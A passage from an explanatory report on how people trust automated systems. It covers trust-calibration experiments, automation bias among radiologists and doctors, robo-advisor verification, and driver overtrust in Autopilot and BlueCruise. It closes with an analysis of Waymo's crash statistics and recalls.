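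The kind of task also matters. A model that misjudges one student has failed at the same job it will do next, but a robot that can't find a meeting room might still be able to find the fire exits. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner. Logg and colleagues' result on attraction shows that this does not always hold.

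Responsibility is the hardest of these explanations to judge from the experiments in the table. Forecasters risked losing their own bonus, whereas the people in the corridor could leave the choice of route to whoever had put an emergency robot there. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested responsibility directly, with students doing a simulated flight task. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer automation-related errors than those who did not. Having to justify a decision gives people a reason to check the machine, but they can do so only if they have other information to compare it with.

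### When reliability rises or falls

A machine's reliability can also change while people are using it. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had people identify the dominant colour in images over 300 trials, with advice from an automated aid. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another, and trust fell in both groups. In a second experiment, the aid improved from 70% to 100%, and trust rose.

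Dalhousie University's *most people dont trust automation*, a post from the laboratory that ran the study, adds that trust in the improving aid kept falling after the aid became perfect. It suggests that people dismissed the aid early and stopped checking it. They also got no feedback on their answers, which would have made the improvement hard to see. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, will agree with a coin-toss aid on 50% of trials and with a perfect one on 70%, so without feedback the perfect aid still appears to be wrong on 30% of trials.

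The laboratory ran two follow-ups. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people answer, see the aid's recommendation and then answer again, and counted how often they switched to agree with it. The images were 51% one colour and 49% the other. Across 80 people, stated trust stayed about the same whether the aid was improving or getting worse. Switching tended to rise with the improving aid and fall with the deteriorating one. Neither trend was clear by itself, but the difference between them was.

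In the other follow-up, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told 80 people the right answer after every trial. Trust still did not follow reliability, so missing feedback was not the whole problem. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with an aid that was no better than chance. This was true even at the end, when the first group's aid was no better than chance, and even when the second group's aid was perfect.

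These experiments come close to the test of warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, in which researchers change a system's quality and see whether trust changes with it. The trust people reported mostly did not change with quality. Their behavior responded more, but people whose aid got worse still became less accurate themselves. Rittenberg and colleagues advise that people start using automation only once it is sufficiently reliable. That would prevent a lasting bad impression, but it would not protect users who form a good first impression and keep it after the machine gets worse.

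Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) report more encouraging results. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, they argue that trust comes from ordinary memory and needs no special mental mechanism. In their computer model, people judge an aid by recalling similar occasions, and recent and frequent experiences count most. Each experience's contribution to a memory's strength shrinks with its age, *t*, as *t*⁻ᵈ. If *d* is 0.5, a common setting in such models, an experience from 100 minutes ago contributes a tenth as much as one from a minute ago.

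They fitted the model to an experiment in which people searched aerial images with help from either an automated assistant or a human commander. The assistant was instant but right only 70% of the time, while the commander was always right but took five seconds. The model's estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to people's ratings. But if the model is right, a run of recent successes should have restored trust in an aid that had become perfect. The switching that Holland and colleagues measured fits this prediction better than the trust ratings do.

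### Faster to lose than to regain

Trust usually falls faster than it rises. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, people worked with a robot on a series of five batteries. When the robot always worked, trust rose over the series, but the only clear gain from one battery to the next was between the first and second. When the robot always failed, trust dropped clearly between most batteries. Part of the difference may be that trust started fairly high, which left less room for it to rise.

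Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose a user thinks a new system is equally likely to be right 99% of the time or 70% of the time. A correct answer raises the probability that it is the better system only from 50% to 59%, because both systems usually get answers right. A wrong answer lowers that probability from 50% to 3%, and the user would then need ten correct answers in a row to get back to 50%. So neither a sharp fall in trust after one mistake nor a slow recovery is in itself a sign of bias. But sensible caution would have worn off for the people in Holland and Neyedli's experiment who started with the coin-toss aid, because they finished with 50 correct recommendations in a row and were told each time that the recommendation was right.

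### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested whether professionals who know a task well catch a machine's mistakes. In the study, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten ratings were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

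| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. If the radiologists had judged each image independently, and the two sets of images were equally difficult, the two columns would be the same. The experiment does not show that AI makes radiologists worse overall, since that depends on how often the AI errs. If 95% of suggestions were right, the figures for the very experienced group would imply an accuracy of about 80%, and the AI would make that group worse only if they scored higher than that without it.

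Trials of real screening have since addressed that larger question. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram for risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The additional cancers could have been harmless, so the follow-up that Gommers and colleagues published in 2026 is more important. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per thousand women compared with 1.76, which was enough to establish that AI-supported screening was no worse.

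MASAI tested the software, thresholds and readers together, and found that the combination worked. It did not measure how often radiologists accepted a wrong score, so its results don't rule out substantial automation bias. A screening programme can improve overall even if its readers miss some cancers they would have caught without the software.

Recent research outside radiology suggests that clinicians still have trouble rejecting bad advice, even after training in using AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. Those who got its normal advice scored 85% on average, and those who got advice with errors planted in three of the cases scored 73%.

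Relying on a good system may also weaken the skills that people need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

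### A robo-advisor with a mathematical proof

People learn unevenly from experience, so a guarantee might serve them better. Testing a program can cover only some of the situations in which it will be used. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input. For a robo-advisor, which invests customers' money automatically, the property might be that it never recommends a risky portfolio to someone who has asked for a safe one. If the proof fails, the checking software can produce an input that violates the property.

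Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether a mathematical proof that a robo-advisor works correctly affects what people say about it and what they do with their money. They asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it to hand to an online bank's adviser. One group got a robo-advisor with no information about its quality, another got one certified by TÜV, a German agency known for inspecting cars, and a third got one that had been mathematically proved to work correctly. The fourth group got a human adviser.

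| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-advisor, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-advisor, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-advisor, verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Verification did not raise stated trust. The verified robo-advisor had the highest median investment, and Tausch and colleagues suggest that proof might influence behaviour without people realizing it. Their own tests give little support for this, because individual investments varied so widely that differences of this size between the three robo-advisors could easily have arisen by chance. People felt they understood the verified robo-advisor better than the one with no information. They also gave the human about €5,600 more on average than the robo-advisors, a statistically significant difference.

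The participants then learned how their investment had done over five years. Half heard that it had gained 10% a year and half that it had lost 3% a year, and the researchers told both groups that market conditions were partly responsible. The returns affected participants' ratings of the advisers far more than certification or proof did. On a seven-point scale of dependability, the successful advisers averaged 4.9 and the unsuccessful ones 3.4. Five years of returns is weak evidence about an adviser's quality, because a bad adviser can do well in a rising market, yet participants treated it as much stronger evidence than a proof.

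The participants had some reason to respond as they did. The money was imaginary, the explanation of verification was brief, and the description of the verified adviser included a warning that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. A proof that an adviser respects its customers' appetite for risk also doesn't show whether it will make them money, which is what most investors want to know. Tausch and colleagues suggest that verification may matter more to the professionals who buy such systems for banks, since they have the time and expertise to find out exactly what has been proved.

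## Driver assistance: when drivers expect more than the system can do

Like the radiologists who received wrong suggestions, people who use driver assistance have to catch a machine's mistakes, but they may have only seconds to do it. Driver assistance combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other cars, with lane centring, which steers to keep the car in its lane. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. Unlike a driverless car, these systems need a driver who watches the road the whole time and takes over when they miss something. More than half of the new models on sale in America in 2023 offered driver assistance, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), which car insurers fund.

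### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways if they keep their eyes on the road. But the cruise control on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E did not slow down for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that this was deliberate, because the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car at high speed, and Ford worried that cars would brake suddenly for no reason. The car also had automatic emergency braking, but Ford would not expect current systems of that kind to react to a stopped car at highway speed at night. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph limit.

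Drivers rarely meet a stopped car on a highway, so they get little practice at taking over when the system fails to handle one. Suppose one system fails every 1,000 miles, and its driver, who expects this, misses one failure in 1,000. Another system fails only every 50,000 miles, or about once every four years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. Its driver has got used to it working and misses one failure in 20. Both cars will crash once every million miles on average, even though the second system is 50 times more reliable.

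These numbers are invented, but studies of real drivers suggest a similar pattern. The NTSB cites research in which a maker's newer systems, which steered for longer without interruption, led drivers to do more non-driving tasks than its older systems did. Drivers come to trust a system because it has performed well, which is usually a good reason. But hundreds of uneventful trips in ordinary traffic give a driver almost no evidence of how the system will respond to a stopped car in the dark.

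### What drivers expect

In a January 2023 survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without any supervision. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a sample of 949 people and a margin of error of 4.3 points. In the same survey, 68% were afraid of fully self-driving cars, so fear of automation is common even though some people expect too much of the systems already on sale. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* describes an earlier AAA survey in which 40% expected such systems to drive the car by themselves. The lower figure in 2023 may not mean people have become better informed, since the earlier question may not have mentioned supervision.

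Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, tested how much the names matter. In a 2018 telephone survey, 2,005 drivers each answered questions about two system names, picked at random from five, without being told which companies made the systems. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other names. Because the names were assigned at random, the name probably caused the difference, although some people may have recognized Autopilot as Tesla's and answered from what they had heard about it. Tesla disagreed with the findings and cited its own research, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds motorists overestimate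 Autopilot’s capabilities; Tesla disagrees*.

One of the other four names was Super Cruise, the only system of the five that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. People were therefore most likely to think hands-free driving was safe with a system that did not allow it, and less likely to think so with the one that did. This is worse than having no resolution, because trust differed between the two systems in the wrong direction.

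Many owners also expect too much of these systems, even though they have more than a name to judge by. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving was 53% for Super Cruise, 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Names can't be the main explanation, because Super Cruise did better than Autopilot in the telephone survey. Its hands-free design probably matters more, and its television adverts, which showed drivers clapping along to a song, may too. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the car from differences between buyers.

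### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in America, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles. It had reviewed 956 crashes when it closed the investigation in April 2024. Investigators set aside 489 for reasons such as too little data or another driver being at fault, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people. In another 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 the car left a slippery road.

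NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the drivers had to react in the 109 frontal crashes with enough data. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators could reconstruct what the driver did, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all.

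Crash records do not show how often people who use Autopilot stop paying attention, because attentive drivers usually brake in time and so few of them appear in the records. But the drivers who crashed had passed Autopilot's own test of attention, which was easy to pass because it mainly checked whether they moved the steering wheel slightly from time to time. In the first fatal crash with driver assistance that the NTSB investigated, in Florida in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

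NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It blamed the gap on pairing a system that did a lot of the driving with weak checks on the driver, and called Tesla an industry outlier. For example, Autopilot's steering switched off if the driver adjusted the wheel, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, while the other makers' systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed.

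Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its American cars with Autopilot in December 2023 and sent them a software update meant to make the warnings more effective. On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it. Two weeks later, investigators wrote that they could not find a difference between the warnings before and after the update (Fortune, 2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that nearly 99% of the cars had received the remedy by January 2026, but this figure does not show whether their drivers are more attentive.

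### A verdict in Florida and a ruling in California

In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages.

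The verdict shows that a jury can hold a carmaker partly responsible even when the driver was plainly at fault, but one verdict is not evidence of how often Autopilot fails. The case also cast doubt on Tesla's records. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, says Tesla had denied having a crash report that the car had sent to it.

California's motor vehicle department accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Full Self-Driving is a more advanced system that also works on city streets but still needs a supervising driver. In December 2025 a judge ruled that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot had been deceptive (letter from the Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla then dropped Autopilot from its marketing to avoid a suspension in the state, according to Rallies' *Tesla’s FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions*. It now calls the other system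 Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise has a less ambitious name than Autopilot and monitors the driver more closely. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the car gives a warning if the driver looks away for five seconds. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated the system favourably against its rivals. In early 2024, however, two Fords using it hit stopped cars at more than 70 mph, without either the drivers or the cars braking. The crashes happened eight days apart and killed three people.

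In San Antonio, a Ford hit a Honda that had stopped at night in the middle lane of a highway. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each time, and at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road was too short for him to recognize the danger but long enough to restart the five-second timer. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

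In Philadelphia, a driver who had been drinking was doing about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when she crashed. The camera data indicated that she was looking ahead for the last five seconds, but a picture taken two seconds before the crash showed an object, probably a phone, in her hand at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position and asked him to look at a phone there, the monitoring system recorded him as looking through the windscreen. As with the disabled alert on the 737 MAX, a user could take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

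The NTSB found that overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to both crashes. According to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk. That driver's crash, in Philadelphia, is therefore a weaker example of overtrust than the one in San Antonio, where the driver was sober and knew the car.

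### Are the supervised systems safer?

Some inattention might be acceptable if driver assistance prevented more crashes than it caused, as Tesla says it does. Electrek reported that in 2026 Tesla's safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) also gives Tesla's figures for its cars when people drive them manually. The apparent benefit depends heavily on whether the system is compared with those manually driven Teslas or with the average driver.

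| Compared with | Miles per major collision | Apparent advantage of Full Self-Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Average American driver | 660,000 | 8.0 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

The average American car is more than 12 years old, and many cars of that age lack automatic emergency braking. Much of the eightfold difference therefore comes from comparing new cars with old ones. Tesla also mostly counts its own crashes only if they set off an airbag or a similar device, but for the national average it uses crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include milder ones. On the other hand, many crashes go unreported to the police, which makes average drivers look safer than they are.

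The last row is the fairest comparison, and Tesla calls this comparison within its own fleet the most direct, because the cars and the method of counting are the same. But drivers choose when to use the system. Suppose it has no effect on safety, and that Teslas crash once every 4 million miles in easy conditions and once every million in hard ones. If 80% of the miles with the system on are easy, but only 20% of the manual miles are, the system will appear 2.1 times safer. Tesla separates highways from other roads, which removes part of this problem, but there are still differences in weather, glare and traffic, and between a modern interstate and a dangerous rural highway.

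The drivers may also differ. Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that people who pay for the system may be older or live where the roads are better. He also objects that Tesla attributes a crash to the system only if it was on within five seconds of the crash, whereas federal crash-reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes control six seconds before a crash, Tesla does not attribute the crash to the system, and it presumably makes manual driving look worse.

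Even a perfect comparison would measure the system together with the person supervising it. When a driver takes over and prevents a crash, that crash never counts against the system. Owners therefore can't learn from the figures how safe the car would be if they stopped watching, which is what they most need to know.

Thai (2026) reports that in July 2026 Tesla claimed 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving in five European countries, over 65 million kilometres. At Tesla's North American rate, that distance would produce only about eight major collisions, so a few more could change the ratio a lot.

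In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) found that Nissan Rogues with driver assistance had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on highways than those with only automatic emergency braking. But they had 43% fewer on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where people would seldom use the system, so something else about the cars or their owners must have caused at least some of the apparent benefit. One cause may have been the headlights, which were often better on the cars with driver assistance. BMW's system showed no significant benefit.

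Cicchino could not tell whether the systems were switched on, and they were older ones, so newer systems may do better. A maker could settle the question by giving a random half of its customers a free subscription and comparing all crashes in the two groups, whether or not the system was on. Without such a test, the evidence does not show whether supervised systems make driving safer or more dangerous.

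### What could keep drivers attentive

Training is the least promising remedy. IIHS taught half of a group of 80 people what the icons on a Mercedes's display meant, then showed everyone videos filmed from behind the wheel. The trained half were better at noticing when lane centring had stopped working, but often could not explain why. The driver in the San Antonio crash knew he was supposed to watch the road, and the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the BlueCruise crashes or in any driver-assistance crash it had investigated before.

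The evidence for rules about names is better, because Teoh's survey assigned the names at random. But the survey measured what people thought was safe, and nobody has shown that renaming a system reduces crashes. Super Cruise owners' habits suggest that the effect of a modest name wears off once people have used the car. Naming rules cost little and may do the most good for people new to a car, such as those renting one.

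Better monitoring addresses the inattention itself. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, now expects cars to warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30. A glance at the road must last two seconds to reset the count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit, but he had already received two warnings in the 30 seconds before the crash, so another might not have saved the Honda's driver. Some systems lock out drivers who ignore repeated warnings, and most of the owners IIHS surveyed said this would make them feel safer. It is still unknown how many crashes either measure prevents.

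Limits on where and how fast a system works do not depend on the driver's attention. Restricting Autopilot to highways without junctions would probably have kept it off in Key Largo. A similar restriction would not have helped in San Antonio or Philadelphia, since both Fords were on roads Ford had approved. A limit on the system's speed might have helped in Philadelphia, where the NTSB thinks the car's emergency braking would have been more likely to work at 45 mph. BlueCruise worked at up to 113 mph when the driver's hands were on the wheel.

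Improving the emergency braking would help inattentive drivers too. From September 2029, most new American cars must be able to avoid hitting a stopped car at up to 62 mph, even in the dark. The NTSB calculated that a car that started braking as far from the Honda as this rule requires would have slowed from 74 mph to about 39 before hitting it. One study the NTSB cites estimates the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

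Makers reply that they told drivers to stay attentive. Ford instructs them in its manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times, and Tesla says its system needs "your active supervision" (quoted in Tesla North, *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims*, 2025). This is a fair answer to the claim that makers hid the need for supervision, and a driver who picks up a phone at 70 mph is at fault whatever the system is called. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the design is unsafe. Makers know from decades of research that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and the people killed in the BlueCruise crashes were driving other cars and never received Ford's warnings.

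## Driverless taxis: a better crash record and a wary public

Nobody aboard a driverless taxi has to watch the road, so its crash record reflects the car's driving alone, without an attentive driver's help. The largest American operator is Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its staff can remotely give a car information in confusing situations, but the car does the driving. By Waymo's figures, its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. Most Americans still say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car.

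### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car has a probability F of causing a death in any given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᶠⁿ when F is small. If that chance is only 5%, a clean record over n miles is good evidence that the true rate is lower than F. Statisticians would then claim 95% confidence. For any level of confidence C, the number of miles comes from setting e⁻ᶠⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n:

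n = −ln(1 − C) / F

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by 1.09 per 100 million). Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles.

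These distances are minimums that apply only if nothing goes wrong. One death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million. Showing that a car drives slightly better than people also takes far more driving than showing that it drives no worse.

| What the driving should establish, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
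|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since begun carrying paying passengers, and by the end of June 2026 it had covered 271 million driverless miles. That is enough to estimate its injury rate well, but only just enough to start estimating its death rate.

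### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts every crash in which a moving or waiting Waymo came into contact with another road user or an object, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
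| Anyone reported injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's researchers calculate crash rates for human drivers from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company's cars operate, leaving out freeways. They increase the number of injury crashes because the federal government estimates that 32% of them go unreported to the police. They also give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since crowded city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

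Correcting for unreported crashes raises the human injury-crash rate by nearly half. Without that correction, Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82%. The airbag comparison includes no such correction and also shows 82% fewer crashes, so the correction can't be the main reason for the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

Waymo's staff did most of this research, though they published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and let anyone download the data. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. Comparing new cars with old ones therefore explains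 very little of Waymo's advantage, though it accounted for much of the advantage Tesla advertised.

### A check by outsiders

The best independent study comes from IIHS, the insurers' research institute. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers reported in the same areas. Waymos also had 81% fewer injury crashes and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

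This method needs no estimate of how many crashes go unreported, but it relies on the judgement of the researchers, who counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Waymo supplied the mileage figure, and nobody outside the company appears to have audited it.

In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues' figures imply 76% fewer, and only 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. The human benchmark explains much of the disagreement. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for the city, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, because they did not correct for unreported crashes and averaged over the whole urban area, including its quieter parts. Waymo is probably right that its cars spend more time on dangerous streets, but the fivefold difference between the benchmarks shows how much the estimated reduction depends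 on which one is used.

Waymo has 55% fewer injury crashes even when the comparison uses the figures least favorable to it: its own injury rate of 0.67, which includes minor complaints of pain, and Teoh and colleagues' human rate of 1.49, which covers only what police recorded. The true reduction is very likely larger.

Waymo's 64 driverless crashes are enough to put the overall reduction between 60% and 75%. Some critics think the sample is too small. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* contrasts 89 Waymo crashes, some with a supervising driver aboard, with 24 million by human drivers. The precision of such a comparison depends mainly on the size of the smaller group. The criticism is fair for particular kinds of crash, such as those involving cyclists. There were only three of these among the 64, so the data are consistent with Waymo hitting cyclists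 much less often than people do or more than three times as often. Waymo's longer record now shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, though that figure comes from the company alone.

About half of the Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty when they crashed, so fewer people were there to get hurt. This helps explain the injury figures but not the airbag figures, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not it has passengers. The human benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. That is the right comparison for a city that wants fewer crashes. But a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a comparison with taxi drivers, and there are no good public figures for that.

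### What the record shows about deaths

In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would have included about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately, but its figures imply three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

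At least one of Waymo's three crashes was fatal. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. If only that crash was fatal, the record would be clearly better than the expected six, since chance would produce one or none about 2% of the time. If all three were fatal, chance would produce three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion, which seems right.

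Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened with their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make it plausible that Waymo prevents deaths by avoiding speeding and drunk driving. But reconstructing crashes that people caused can't reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

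### Closed lanes, school buses and police officers

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company began carrying the public in November 2025. A passenger who trusted a Waymo on a freeway because of the 82% figure was applying a good record to conditions it did not cover, as people had done with the 737 MAX.

From April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones more than a dozen times, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides in May, updated the software and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. On 5 November three Waymos entered another closed construction zone, on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

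California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driving there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. It filed two recalls on 19 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports 4,488 cars and 11 closed-lane incidents since the start of October. One recall was for the closed-lane fault, which Waymo was still working to fix. The other followed a crash in May, when an officer directing traffic waved a Waymo to a stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car, and it drove on into another vehicle. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault before filing the recall.

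None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision, so they don't count toward a crash rate. If one such incident in a hundred injured a worker, there would still be about a 90% chance of no injuries in 11 incidents. They are near misses, like the misunderstanding over the approach to Dulles in 1974, and they show a hazard before it has hurt enough people to appear in the statistics.

Waymo's fixes have not always worked. It recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they had passed school buses that were flashing red lights. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations that federal regulators are now examining happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. A software update can correct thousands of cars at once, which is impossible with human drivers, but a shared fault can also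 send three cars into the same construction zone.

The public should therefore trust Waymo less near a police officer directing traffic than on an ordinary city street. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), says the data show that the cars are safer than human drivers but often can't understand context. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher who criticized Tesla's figures, welcomed California's ban as firmer than earlier responses.

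### What Cruise left out

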